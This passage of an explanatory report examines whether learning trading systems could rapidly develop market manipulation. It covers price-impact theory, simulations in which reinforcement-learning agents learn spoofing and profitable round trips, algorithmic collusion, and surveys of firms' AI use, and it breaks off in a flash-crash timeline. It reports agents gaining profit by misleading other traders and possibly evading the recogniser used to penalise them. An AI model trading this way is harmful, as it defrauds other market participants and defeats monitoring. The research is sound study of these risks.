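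The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the impact, and a careless estimate can start a new feedback loop. If the estimate uses only recent data, a shock raises the measured volatility, the higher volatility lowers the value of every holding, and managers sell in response, causing another shock. Caccioli and colleagues therefore suggest measuring over perhaps six months and leaving out the latest week or so. A reward built that way changes little in a brief panic, but it is slow to adjust when buyers really have disappeared.

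### When moving the price really does pay

In the table, selling exactly reversed the effect of buying on the price. Real prices may not respond so symmetrically. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) study round trips, or series of trades in which the amounts bought and sold add up to zero. They call a round trip a price manipulation if its expected profit is positive, and ask which forms of market impact rule out such profits.

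Their answer depends on separating permanent impact, which stays in the price, from temporary impact, which affects only the trade that causes it. If impact doesn't vary over time, permanent impact has to be linear, so a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far. It also has to be symmetric, so a sale moves the price as far as a purchase of the same size. Temporary impact can take many other forms.

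If purchases move the price further than sales do, a trader can profit by buying and then selling the same amount, because the price doesn't fall all the way back. If large trades move the price less per share than small ones, a trader can profit by buying in small pieces and selling in one block. A trader can sometimes profit even when price impact is linear, if it changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10, each of the first two purchases of one unit raises it by 1, and the market then becomes so liquid that a sale does not move it. The trader pays 11 and 12, sells both units at 12 and makes a profit of 1. There is no such profit if the market becomes less liquid instead.

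Jim Gatheral extended this work in 2010 to price impact that fades with time. According to *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), his model permits manipulation when impact is nonlinear and decays exponentially. He also derived conditions that impact must meet to rule out manipulation, but *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites later work in which a market could meet those conditions and still allow a profitable round trip.

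Measured impact is clearly not linear, since under the square-root rule an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. This doesn't show that real markets are open to manipulation, because the measurements mix permanent and temporary impact, and Caccioli and colleagues argue that real order flow breaks the assumptions behind the case for linearity. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) looks for a curved form of permanent impact that still rules out profitable round trips. The 2026 model also has curved impact and no profitable round trips, but its proof covers costs measured in logarithms of the price, not in money. It also leaves aside cases where a trader who has to sell anyway can do so more cheaply by buying a little along the way.

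Whether a round trip is profitable can also depend on the starting price. In the order-book model of *Optimal trade execution in an order book model with stochastic liquidity parameters* (2020), no round trip is profitable if the price starts at its undisturbed level, but some may be once earlier trades have moved it away from that level. Theory therefore leaves open how often a live market offers such profits.

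When price impact rules out profitable round trips, a learning system that pushes the price gains only on paper, and valuing its positions at their sale price removes that gain. But when such round trips are possible, the gain is real, and an accurate measure of profit will reinforce the manipulation. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) report in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that learning agents have found profitable round trips in simulated markets.

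A system with a large share of the volume would probably learn fastest to exploit round trips, in which it buys and then sells the same amount. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, the expected profit from an exploitable round trip grows roughly with the square of the number of trades in it, while the risk grows more slowly, so the profit from larger round trips is easier to distinguish from noise. Learning takes at least as long as one round trip, because the system can't know the result until it has sold.

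One way to weaken the lesson is to penalise the system's reward according to how far its own orders move the price. An execution system would then trade more slowly, and the market might move against it before it finished. Penalising round trips themselves would not suit a market maker, which is supposed to buy and sell the same share all day.

### Experience supplied by other traders

Other traders provide most of the data a system learns from, and some of them gain if it learns the wrong thing. Perdomo and colleagues study a version of this problem in which people change the data a model uses to assess them. In their simulation, loan applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any more likely to repay. They change each detail in proportion to the weight the model gives it, so the details the model relies on most become the least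 trustworthy.

The equivalent in a market is spoofing, or placing false orders. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models it as a way to get around a shortage of willing buyers or sellers. A frozen system may be fooled by false orders every day without changing its rule. An adaptive system changes its rule in response, and the change remains after the orders have gone. It may learn to discount such orders, which protects it. But if somebody makes a false pattern profitable for a while, the system may learn to rely on it, and that person can then predict its reaction and trade against it.

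The running average from the previous section gives a rough idea of the speed. If misleading observations replaced all others, the estimate would move halfway to the false value after 69 updates at a step size of 0.01, or 693 at 0.001. At ten updates a second, that would take about 7 or 69 seconds. If only a tenth of the observations were misleading, the estimate would end up no more than about a tenth of the way to the false value. A thinly traded share is therefore more exposed than a heavily traded one, because one trader can supply a larger part of its data.

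Other traders can also change the reward if it depends on the latest price. In the earlier example, another trader who bought 100 shares would add $100 to the reward for whatever the agent had just done. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) warns that when large portfolios are marked too closely to market prices, a modest volume of trading by a manipulator, or from a typing mistake, can trigger large trades.

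Using an average price over several minutes, or capping how far one observation can move an estimate, would make the reward harder to distort. But in a real crash, the average lags behind the market, and the cap limits the effect of a genuine loss as if it were suspicious data.

The arithmetic makes the evidence for this route look more direct than it is. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants respond to each released model but have no money at stake in a market, whereas a trader who tries to mislead a rival has to risk capital and may lose it to a faster trader. The mechanism is sound, but the simulation can't show how often misleading a rival would be profitable.

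### Two systems that learn from each other's trades

Nobody needs to intend any deception for one system's trades to mislead another. Suppose two firms run similar systems, and each system's purchases raise the price by 0.6 cents for every cent it forecasts. Either system alone is stable and settles at a forecast of 2.5 cents when the true rise is 1 cent. When both trade the same share, each one's data contain the other's purchases as well as its own:

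new forecast = 1 + 0.6 × own old forecast + 0.6 × the other's old forecast

If both start at zero, their forecasts are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, the same as for the single system with b at 1.2. Hardt does not discuss rival traders, but his more general result covers predictions that affect one another and leads to the same answer. Each firm could test its own system thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

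How quickly a feedback loop between two trading systems escalates depends on their combined share of trading volume and how often they update. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* finds that a small investor's isolated orders have little lasting effect on prices unless they coincide with what the rest of the market is doing. Systems trained on the same data with similar rewards are likely to trade in the same direction, so the size of each one is a poor guide to their combined effect on prices.

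This kind of crowding can happen without learning. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) attributes the stock market crash of 1987 to unwarranted trust in one theory, the Black–Scholes method of hedging options. Learning can also make two systems that start out different become alike while they trade.

If one firm freezes its system when both forecasts have reached 3.64 cents, the other system's forecast still climbs to nearly 8 cents. It then settles, because that system is stable when the first is frozen.

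A penalty on large forecasts helps here too, if it is large enough for the number of similar systems in the market. A penalty of 0.6 fully corrects either system when it trades alone. With both in the market, it stops the forecasts from growing without limit but leaves each at 2.5 cents, and with a third such system they grow without limit again. A firm cannot see how many similar systems it faces, but it could instead make the penalty rise whenever the rest of the market trades in the same direction as its own system. The system would then hold back from crowded trades, including those in which everyone is buying because of good news.

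## Simulated markets: what learning agents pick up and how long it takes

Theory shows how a trading system could come to manipulate a market, but not whether a program trained only to make a profit would do so. Researchers test this in simulated markets, where they choose the reward, know the other traders' rules and can rerun the same trading day with one thing changed. A simulation contains only the opportunities its designers included, so the results depend heavily on what the agent could do and what it was rewarded for.

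### Learning to spoof

In the simplest experiment, spoofing is a predefined move that the agent can choose. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues represent a trader's portfolio as a position on a small grid, where each square is a different holding of two futures contracts. Moving to a new square means trading a contract and carries a penalty of 1, while reaching the target portfolio earns a reward of 1. An obstacle on one square represents a contract that nobody is willing to trade, and a spoofing move can shift the obstacle to another square.

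The researchers found the best moves by value iteration, which calculates them from a complete description of the grid. The trader does not learn by trial and error, so the study has no training time to convert. Spoofing was among the best moves in most squares, usually tied with an honest one. From a square next to the obstacle, a spoofer reached the target in two moves, compared with four for an honest trader. When each spoofing move carried a penalty of 4.53, more than four times the value of the target, only honest moves were best. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten, spoofing remained among the best moves in some squares.

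This shows that spoofing can be a sensible response to a shortage of trading partners, but not how often it is profitable in real markets. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose a grid on which spoofing could be profitable and note that it may not be on others.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent that could spoof only by combining actions that are not spoofing on their own. It can buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, refresh that bid, cancel it, sell everything or do nothing. The simulated exchange also has 500 traders who place orders at random around a private valuation, 500 who compare the market price with such a valuation, and ten fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the balance of orders in the book.

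The agent uses Q-learning with a table of estimates. It observes at most seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares and whether selling now would meet its profit target, so the table covers at most 128 situations and has at most 768 entries. Its reward is the money it makes or loses on closing a position, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained each agent from scratch for ten full market days, tested it for ten more, and ran ten separate experiments for each version.

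To tell whether an agent was spoofing, he built a recogniser, a neural network that scores 20 successive order actions between 0 and 1. Its data consisted of about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2 per cent of them from a spoofing program he had written by hand. The network he chose missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms on sequences held back for testing.

| Agent | Mean daily profit ($) | Mean recogniser score | Mean result of the order-book traders ($) |
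|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written, spoofing | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| The same, with reward cut by the recogniser | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| The same, with choices steered by the recogniser | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

The learner with all actions earned about 150 times as much as the one that could not cancel orders. The table shows the all-action learner's profit at the largest order size Byrd tried. At smaller sizes, its mean profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997. Nobody told it to spoof, and its reward included only profit and trading costs. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that a program can learn to manipulate a market just by being rewarded for profit.

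The simulation made spoofing easy to learn, though. Byrd had already checked that a hand-written program could spoof profitably using the same actions. The order-book traders follow a simple rule and keep responding to the false bids however much they lose. Real firms that lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day would change their rule or leave the market, and the spoofer's profit would shrink.

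### What the recogniser changed

Byrd used the recogniser to discourage spoofing in two ways. The first multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. In the second, the recogniser scores the agent's recent actions together with each possible next action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose an action that would raise the score.

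Both versions earned about two-thirds less than the unguided learner. They also avoided its rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accidentally filled the false bids. The recogniser detected almost no spoofing by either version.

But the same recogniser both guided the agents and scored the result, so a low score could also mean that they had learned to mislead others in a way it does not detect. The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect this, since the order-book traders still lost about $85,000 with a guided agent in the market, some 50 times as much as with an honest one. Part of that loss may be legitimate, because the guided agents could place patient bids that the restricted learner could not. A second recogniser, trained on different examples and not used to guide the agents, would help to separate the two explanations. Byrd stresses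 that such guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects.

### Round trips against a price formula

Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated a market with no other traders, in which a formula moves the price after each of the agent's trades. The agent can trade up to 15 units at each of 21 steps and has to finish with as many units as it started with. The lasting effect of a trade on the price grows with the trade's size to the power of 0.1, so doubling a trade increases its effect by only about 7 per cent. This strong curvature makes some round trips profitable.

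The learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses one neural network to choose the size of each trade and another to estimate the trade's value. After 500 practice round trips, the researchers tested the agent on 1,000 more. At a noise level of 0.002 or 0.003 per step, it made a small but statistically significant profit of about 0.0005 per round trip. At 0.0168, a level based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, its profit was indistinguishable from zero. With the same amount of data, a conventional method that first estimated the price formula and then calculated the best trades lost money on average at all three noise levels. With ten times as much data and little noise, the conventional method earned more than the agent.

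The reward makes it hard to say what the agent discovered. At each step, the reward equals the price times the amount traded, less a penalty for large trades. Purchases count as positive amounts, so the agent is rewarded for spending money on units. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one, as the rules required. When the researchers reversed the sign, it learned to sell first. Both patterns are profitable under this price formula, so the agent may have manipulated the price because its reward favoured continued trading in one direction, rather than because it learned that doing so was profitable. Tsaknaki and colleagues also trace the direction to the form of the reward.

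The noise level supports this reading. At 0.003, the test result implies that it would take about 730 round trips for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero, but the agent settled on its pattern after 500. At the noise level based on Microsoft, it would take about 5,800 round trips.

A second study from July 2026 used a reward that does measure profit. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put one large investor among 20,000 small ones who tend to buy after prices have risen. The large investor is a neural network with 530 weights, and its reward is the return on its portfolio after 2,000 trading days. An evolutionary method adjusts the weights between runs, so the policy stays fixed within each run.

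The trained network repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push the price up, sold for 130 days and waited for 28. Its mean return over 20 runs was 37.7 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year. Simultaneous buying and selling was a built-in option, but when the researchers removed its effect on the price, the return rose slightly and the cycles continued.

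In a simplified version of the model, the cycles occur only when price impact is curved rather than proportional to order size. They persist without the small investors, so the price formula is enough to sustain them. Both studies therefore show that a learner can exploit a flaw in a price formula. They provide less evidence about real markets, where a trader on the other side can notice the pattern and stop going along with it.

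### Agents whose reward asks for the behaviour

In some experiments, the designers write the suspicious behaviour into the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. All three types receive a reward for return relative to volatility, less trading costs and a penalty for holding the asset in a crash. They differ in what the designers added:

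- The arbitrageur pays extra penalties for volatility and for frequent trading. Nothing in its reward encourages manipulation or herding.
- The manipulator earns a bonus for changing its position and gives little weight to later rewards. The researchers use this as a stand-in for front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders) and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity).
- The herd-follower earns a bonus for holding more after a price rise and less after a fall.

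Each agent can hold nothing, a half position or a full one. The researchers trained the agents with deep Q-learning and with a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They then counted the hours in which a strategy lost more than 2 per cent. Herd-followers had the most episodes of such losses, though also the shortest, while manipulators had the fewest and longest.

These results cannot show that profit leads to manipulation, because the only agent called a manipulator received a bonus for frequent trading. It also could not manipulate anything, since the agents' orders do not affect prices in this experiment. The researchers describe the findings as motivating evidence, based on one training run per configuration and visual inspection of charts.

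A theoretical follow-up, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), explains part of the pattern. It proves that a large enough bonus makes a herd-follower with a short planning horizon buy after a rise and sell after a fall, whatever the market then does. It also shows that a herd-follower reacting to the last price move can have at most two bad periods in a row, because it sells half of a full position after each fall and soon holds nothing that can lose value. The trained agents reacted to moves over 4 and 24 hours, so the proof does not cover them exactly, but their short episodes may result more from the rules of the experiment than from anything they learned.

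In one unintended result, the arbitrageur trained with the second method learned to hold nothing on two of the three cryptocurrencies. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to the strong penalty on volatility. Holding nothing avoided the penalty but made the agent useless as a trader, although it would not have harmed the market.

### Cartel-like profits without an agreement

All the agents discussed so far learn alone. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) argues against studying them this way because each learner's environment consists partly of other learners, which are also changing.

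In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate speculators who have private information about an asset and learn to trade on it through reinforcement learning. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly reflects what they know and little profit remains. They earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each one can gain by trading heavily while the others hold back. Dou and colleagues find that the speculators can sustain profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

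They identify two ways for this to happen. The first depends on punishment. Suppose two speculators earn $12 each per round when both are cautious and $10 each when both trade heavily. If only one trades heavily, it earns $15 that round, a gain of $3. But its purchases move the price, and if the other responds by trading heavily for the next two rounds, the one that deviated earns $2 less in each. With a discount factor of 0.97, that loss is worth $3.82, more than the $3 gain, so trading heavily doesn't pay. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that such algorithms can learn to trigger penalties automatically when prices reveal a deviation.

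This only works if the price is a reliable sign of what the other speculator did. When there is a lot of noise, the second route takes over, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial stupidity" in slides for a European Central Bank forum. He calls the mechanism over-pruning, meaning that the learners discard good options too readily. If heavy trading does badly several times by chance, the system lowers its estimate of that strategy and stops choosing it, so it gets few new results that could correct the mistake. If it overestimates a cautious strategy, it keeps using that strategy and soon discovers the error.

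The two routes could differ greatly in speed. To learn the punishment in the example, a system must learn that heavy trading is ultimately worth about $0.80 less than caution. If the outcome of each trial has a standard deviation of $10, it takes about 600 trials to distinguish that difference from zero. A system that makes ten decisions a second and tries heavy trading once in a hundred decisions would need about 100 minutes, even if the other speculator already punished reliably.

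A single trade can cause over-pruning. Suppose there is no punishment, so heavy trading is worth $15 on average and caution $12, but results have a standard deviation of $50. With a step size of 0.1, there is a 27 per cent chance that one heavy trade loses more than $15, which is enough to lower the estimate from $15 to below $12. With a step size of 0.001, the estimate is rarely more than about $2 from the true value, and the system seldom drops the better option.

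These invented figures illustrate how collusion could begin within minutes, but they aren't evidence that it does. Collusion requires both speculators to become cautious and stay cautious while they are still exploring. The finding of Dou and colleagues concerns the profits that the learners can sustain, not how quickly an established market could become collusive. According to Goldstein's slides, collusion makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Unlike a sudden crash, these are losses that other traders could bear for a long time without noticing.

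### Provoking the trend followers

Newer work from the same group comes closer to modelling sudden instability. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes research in which informed speculators manipulate trend followers. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the model includes a small number of these speculators, along with trend followers and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against a mispricing.

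The speculators use "AI planning", anticipating how today's trades will shape the situations they face later. They learn to buy heavily at the same time, which draws in the trend followers and creates a bubble. They then sell together, and the price crashes. A system that considers only the next trade would rate the buying as unprofitable, because buying at rising prices makes money only if somebody later buys at still higher ones.

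The result depends on who else is in the market. Without trend followers, nobody would keep buying as the price rose, and arbitrageurs with enough money could end the bubble early by selling into it. The model therefore shows what planning agents can do to a vulnerable market. How long they need to learn the plan is a separate question, and each bubble and crash would give them only one complete example to learn from.

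In Aldridge's theoretical model, a related result arises without any planning. A group of herd-followers buys after every rise, and other traders can join them, trade against them or stay out. Trading against the herd always loses money, but joining it can be profitable. Each trader who joins makes the price more likely to keep moving in the same direction, which makes joining more profitable for the next one. Learning therefore pushes traders towards either all joining or none joining, depending on how many join at the start.

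Market makers who earn the spread can absorb some of this pressure. But once the number of traders riding the herd exceeds a threshold, the market makers leave all at once, and they return only after the number of riders has fallen well below that threshold. The market can therefore change abruptly even though each trader learns gradually. The model assumes a permanent supply of herd-followers who ignore their losses, and each of its trading periods could represent a second or a day.

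### Trained agents in a changing market

The experiments above examine what untrained agents learn, while Fernández Vicente's thesis examines whether a trained market maker should keep learning. His simulated market changes with the number of rival learning market makers. He trained agents against none, one, five and seven rivals, then compared ways of coping when conditions no longer matched the training.

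He examines three ways for an agent to keep learning without losing what it already knows. The first two are replay and EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. The third freezes the early layers of the neural network, which hold its more general knowledge, and trains only the later layers on new data. This limits how much of the policy recent trades can change, but it relies on the general knowledge still applying after the market has changed.

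In the thesis, Fernández Vicente also proposes a different kind of adaptation, which combines several policies trained in advance. A statistical method called discounted Thompson sampling adjusts each policy's weight as results come in, giving older results gradually less influence. Such a system can respond quickly to a change without rewriting any of its policies, so testers can examine every policy before release. They would still have to examine the weighting rule, because a run of misleading results could shift weight to a policy that does not suit the market.

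More information did not always help. In a related experiment, Fernández Vicente gave market makers three extra measures of the price trend, and they performed worse over 150 simulated trading sessions. Tripling the length of training brought no significant improvement. He suggests that a market maker concerned with the current spread and its inventory may have little use for trends.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the situation in the claim, because its agents are already competent when the market changes. But a change in the number of rivals is milder than a sudden sell-off, and the reward measures trading performance, not manipulation. A more direct test would expose three groups of agents to the same sell-off: trained agents that keep learning, frozen copies of them and untrained agents. If the agents that kept learning did worse than their frozen copies, continued learning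 would be the cause.

### From training steps to clock time

The table converts training lengths into time in two ways, because the same length can look short or long depending on the conversion. One column assumes ten steps a second, the rate used in the theory sections. The other gives the market time that the simulation represents, with 6.5 trading hours in a day.

| Study | Training | At ten steps a second | Market time represented |
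|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd | 10 market days | Depends on decisions per day | 65 trading hours |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | 500 round trips of 21 steps | 17.5 minutes | About 195 trading days |
| Zhou and colleagues (one run) | 2,000 daily steps | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 8 years |
| Aldridge and colleagues (one pass through all the data) | 17,280 hourly steps | 29 minutes | Nearly 2 years |

The 195-day figure uses Tsaknaki and colleagues' assumption that an average large order takes 0.39 days. The row for Zhou and colleagues covers only one test of one set of weights, and an evolutionary method needs many such tests.

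The third column mostly measures computing time, which makes learning within minutes look easy. A firm can run 10,500 updates on stored data in a few minutes, or in seconds on a faster machine. But a system that learns from live trades has to wait for other traders to react and prices to move, and 195 days of price moves can't be compressed into 15 minutes. The last column is therefore the better guide to these experiments as their designers set them up.

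Learning could be faster in a market where each attempt takes less time. If an agent completed a round trip in about two seconds, it could make 500 of them in 17.5 minutes. It would also face less noise, because prices usually move less in two seconds than in two and a half hours. But it would learn the same behaviour only if its trades affected the price in the same way at that speed, which Tsaknaki and colleagues did not test.

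Byrd's result is the easiest to imagine happening faster, because his agent had such a small table to fill. If the agent made no more than 300 decisions per simulated day, or one every 78 seconds, its ten days of training would fit into five minutes at ten decisions a second. Ten days is also an upper limit on how long the agent took to start spoofing. Byrd measured the agents after training and did not try to find when spoofing began, so it may have begun much earlier.

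None of these experiments directly shows harmful behaviour emerging within minutes of market time. Byrd's shows that a simple learner can develop such behaviour within days. The cycles that Zhou and colleagues found would take years of live experience to emerge.

### Learning from nothing and drifting from a good policy

Most of these training times are also for untrained agents, which have to learn what every action does. A firm needs to know how quickly a system that has traded well for days could drift. Such a system already has reasonable estimates for each action, and a single change in their ranking can be enough to alter its behaviour, so drift could be much faster than learning from nothing.

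Byrd's learning rule can be used to estimate how much faster. The step size for each entry starts at 1 and falls as the agent revisits it, but never below 0.1. Suppose a trained agent values honest trading at $500 and values at zero each action in a three-step spoofing sequence: place a false bid, refresh it, and sell. A successful sequence earns $6,000, all of it at the sale. With the step size at its minimum, the first success raises the estimate for the sale to $600. The second starts to raise the estimate for refreshing the bid, and the third starts to raise the estimate for placing it. If the discount is negligible, the estimate for placing the bid exceeds the value of honest trading after 11 successes.

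How long that takes depends on how often the agent tries the sequence. If an opportunity arises every ten seconds and the agent takes it each time, 11 successes take less than two minutes. If it tries the sequence at only one opportunity in 20, they take about 37 minutes. With a step size of 0.01, the agent would need about 100 successes, which would take more than five hours at that lower rate. Failed attempts would add to all these times.

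Trained systems often experiment less than new ones, which makes rapid drift less likely. Tsaknaki and colleagues reduce the random part of their agent's trades as training goes on. An agent that has stopped experimenting may never try a false bid, even if it would be profitable. Continued experiments can make behaviour less stable. Aldridge and colleagues report that random actions during training made their deep Q-learning agents switch abruptly between policies. Even without experiments, an update can change a neural network's preferred action, as Schaul and colleagues found in video games.

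Byrd's simulated exchange would be a good place to measure drift. Researchers could train an agent while the order-book traders are absent, so that false bids would mislead nobody. After several days of honest trading, they could add those traders, keep learning switched on and record the recogniser's score every minute. Running a copy of the agent with learning switched off on the same days would show how much of any change came from learning.

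## Live markets: what firms use and what fast failures show

Simulated agents can learn to manipulate a market, but that matters to real investors only if firms let learning systems trade with real money. Surveys of financial firms give a rough idea of how often they do. Most of these surveys count "AI" or "machine learning", but a program can use either and still be frozen, meaning that it doesn't learn while it trades.

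### What British firms let their agents do

The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, with detailed questions about AI agents.

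Of the 105 firms, 80 per cent already used agents, mostly to help people make decisions. In 46 per cent, agents could act within preset rules, and in 22 per cent they could act but needed a person's approval for some steps. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9 per cent used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to within the next 12 months.

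That 9 per cent is a share of all firms that answered the full survey, and some of them may hardly trade. The share could be higher among firms that trade all day. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

These figures measure autonomy, not learning. An agent with broad autonomy may run on a model whose weights never change. A learning program that splits up large orders within preset rules would fall into the 46 per cent, if its owner called it an agent. The survey suggests that few British firms hand trading to autonomous agents, but it doesn't measure the number of adaptive trading systems.

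JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story of 13 November relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that financial firms worldwide report wider use of generative and agentic AI than of reinforcement learning, though it covers the whole industry and not only trading.

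### What the Dutch regulator found inside trading algorithms

An older study is more relevant because it examined how the algorithms work. In 2022 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) sent a questionnaire to firms that trade at high speed with their own money, then interviewed their specialists. The study covered four major firms, according to the AFM's announcement.

AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* estimates that 80 to 100 per cent of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all the models used supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples with known answers. They predicted prices from hundreds or thousands of inputs, mainly measures of the order book such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last few microseconds.

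The learned model only made predictions. Programmers had decided in advance whether the algorithm would send, change or cancel an order in response to each one. The AFM found no firm using reinforcement learning, although most of the firms thought it might become promising.

The firms did update their models' weights regularly, and the AFM notes that this could change how an algorithm behaves. It doesn't say how often they did so, and "regularly" could mean once a week or every few seconds. Weekly updates would make these frozen systems with scheduled retraining, while updates every few seconds would be online learning on a large scale, in some of the fastest-trading firms in Europe.

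A system with fixed actions can't learn to spoof as Byrd's simulated agent did, by putting together its own sequence of bids and cancellations. But it can still develop a runaway forecast that feeds on the system's own market impact. That loop needs only a learned forecast and a fixed rule for buying on it, and the Dutch firms had both. The AFM also warns that a trader who places false orders may be able to steer the firms' models, because they rely so heavily on the order book and rival firms use similar inputs. With so many inputs, the victim may also take longer to notice.

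The AFM thinks an algorithm using reinforcement learning would probably learn to manipulate the market if its goal was profit and other algorithms could be manipulated. This is an informed opinion, based partly on discussions with academics, rather than a report of an actual case.

The study is also old, and the AFM warned at the time that its findings were a snapshot and did not represent all high-frequency trading. A later survey of 323 firms, the AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), reports that 72 per cent of proprietary traders use AI or plan to within a year. Its definition of AI is broad, so the figure does not show whether they use reinforcement learning. In April 2026 the AFM warned that AI-driven trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, and announced tighter supervision (TradeInformer, *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading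 raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*, 2026).

### Aiden and LOXM

Two large banks, RBC and JPMorgan, have talked publicly about trading systems that learn. Their systems, Aiden and LOXM, execute orders after somebody else has decided what to buy or sell. JPMorgan can therefore use a learning system without letting AI decide trades. This also limits what can go wrong. A system with 50,000 shares to sell for a client can sell them too fast, at bad prices or in a way that misleads other traders, but its task doesn't involve building up a large holding of its own.

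The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using LOXM in its European share-trading business and that the system drew on lessons from billions of past trades, some real and some simulated. Its use of past trades suggests that LOXM learned before it traded or between sessions, though it may also have been updated during the day. *Idiosyncrasies and Challenges of Data Driven Learning in Electronic Trading*, a 2018 paper by JPMorgan researchers Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, describes an engine that places orders using reinforcement learning and has a bounded set of actions. Such a bound restricts what a system can learn to do, whenever it learns.

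It is unclear from RBC Borealis' description whether Aiden's weights change during the trading day. RBC could settle this by publishing when they change. Until then, Aiden is good evidence that banks use reinforcement learning with clients' money, but not that they let a system update its policy while it trades.

### No confirmed case so far

The best evidence for the claim would be a first-hand account, backed by saved models and order records, from a firm whose system traded well for days and then learned harmful behaviour within minutes. No such account appears in the AFM's study, the published summaries of the British survey, or the public descriptions of Aiden and LOXM. A survey about the use of AI is unlikely to include one, but the claim remains unconfirmed in live markets.

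One explanation is that it has happened very rarely or never, because so few firms let a system learn its own actions while trading. The Dutch firms' systems in 2022 could not have taught themselves to spoof, because programmers had fixed the systems' actions.

A firm might also have had such a case without knowing it. Only around half of the firms in the full British survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that controls were stronger before release than after it. Several of the Dutch firms told the AFM that an algorithm should be judged on its orders and not on how it arrived at them. A firm that takes this view can spot bad trades, but it may have no reason to keep the records that would show what caused them. Online learning makes this worse because each update replaces the previous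 policy. Unless the firm saved a copy while it was in use, the policy that did the damage may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

A firm that did know would have good reasons to keep quiet. A useful account would describe the reward, the inputs and the speed of learning, which rivals could use to mislead the next version. If the behaviour was manipulative, publishing it could invite an investigation and legal claims from other traders. If a position limit had stopped the system after a few minutes, the firm might treat the loss as an ordinary bad day.

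Regulators may see more evidence than the public does. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, but these reports need not become public. Secrecy can explain why no case is known, but it is not evidence that a case exists.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Official investigators have documented two very fast failures of automated trading. They attributed neither to online learning, so these failures are evidence of how quickly automated trading can do damage, not of how quickly a system can learn.

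On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell by another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Much of their report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

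A large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

| New York time | What happened in the E-mini |
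|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The selling program starts. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries buy many of the contracts. |
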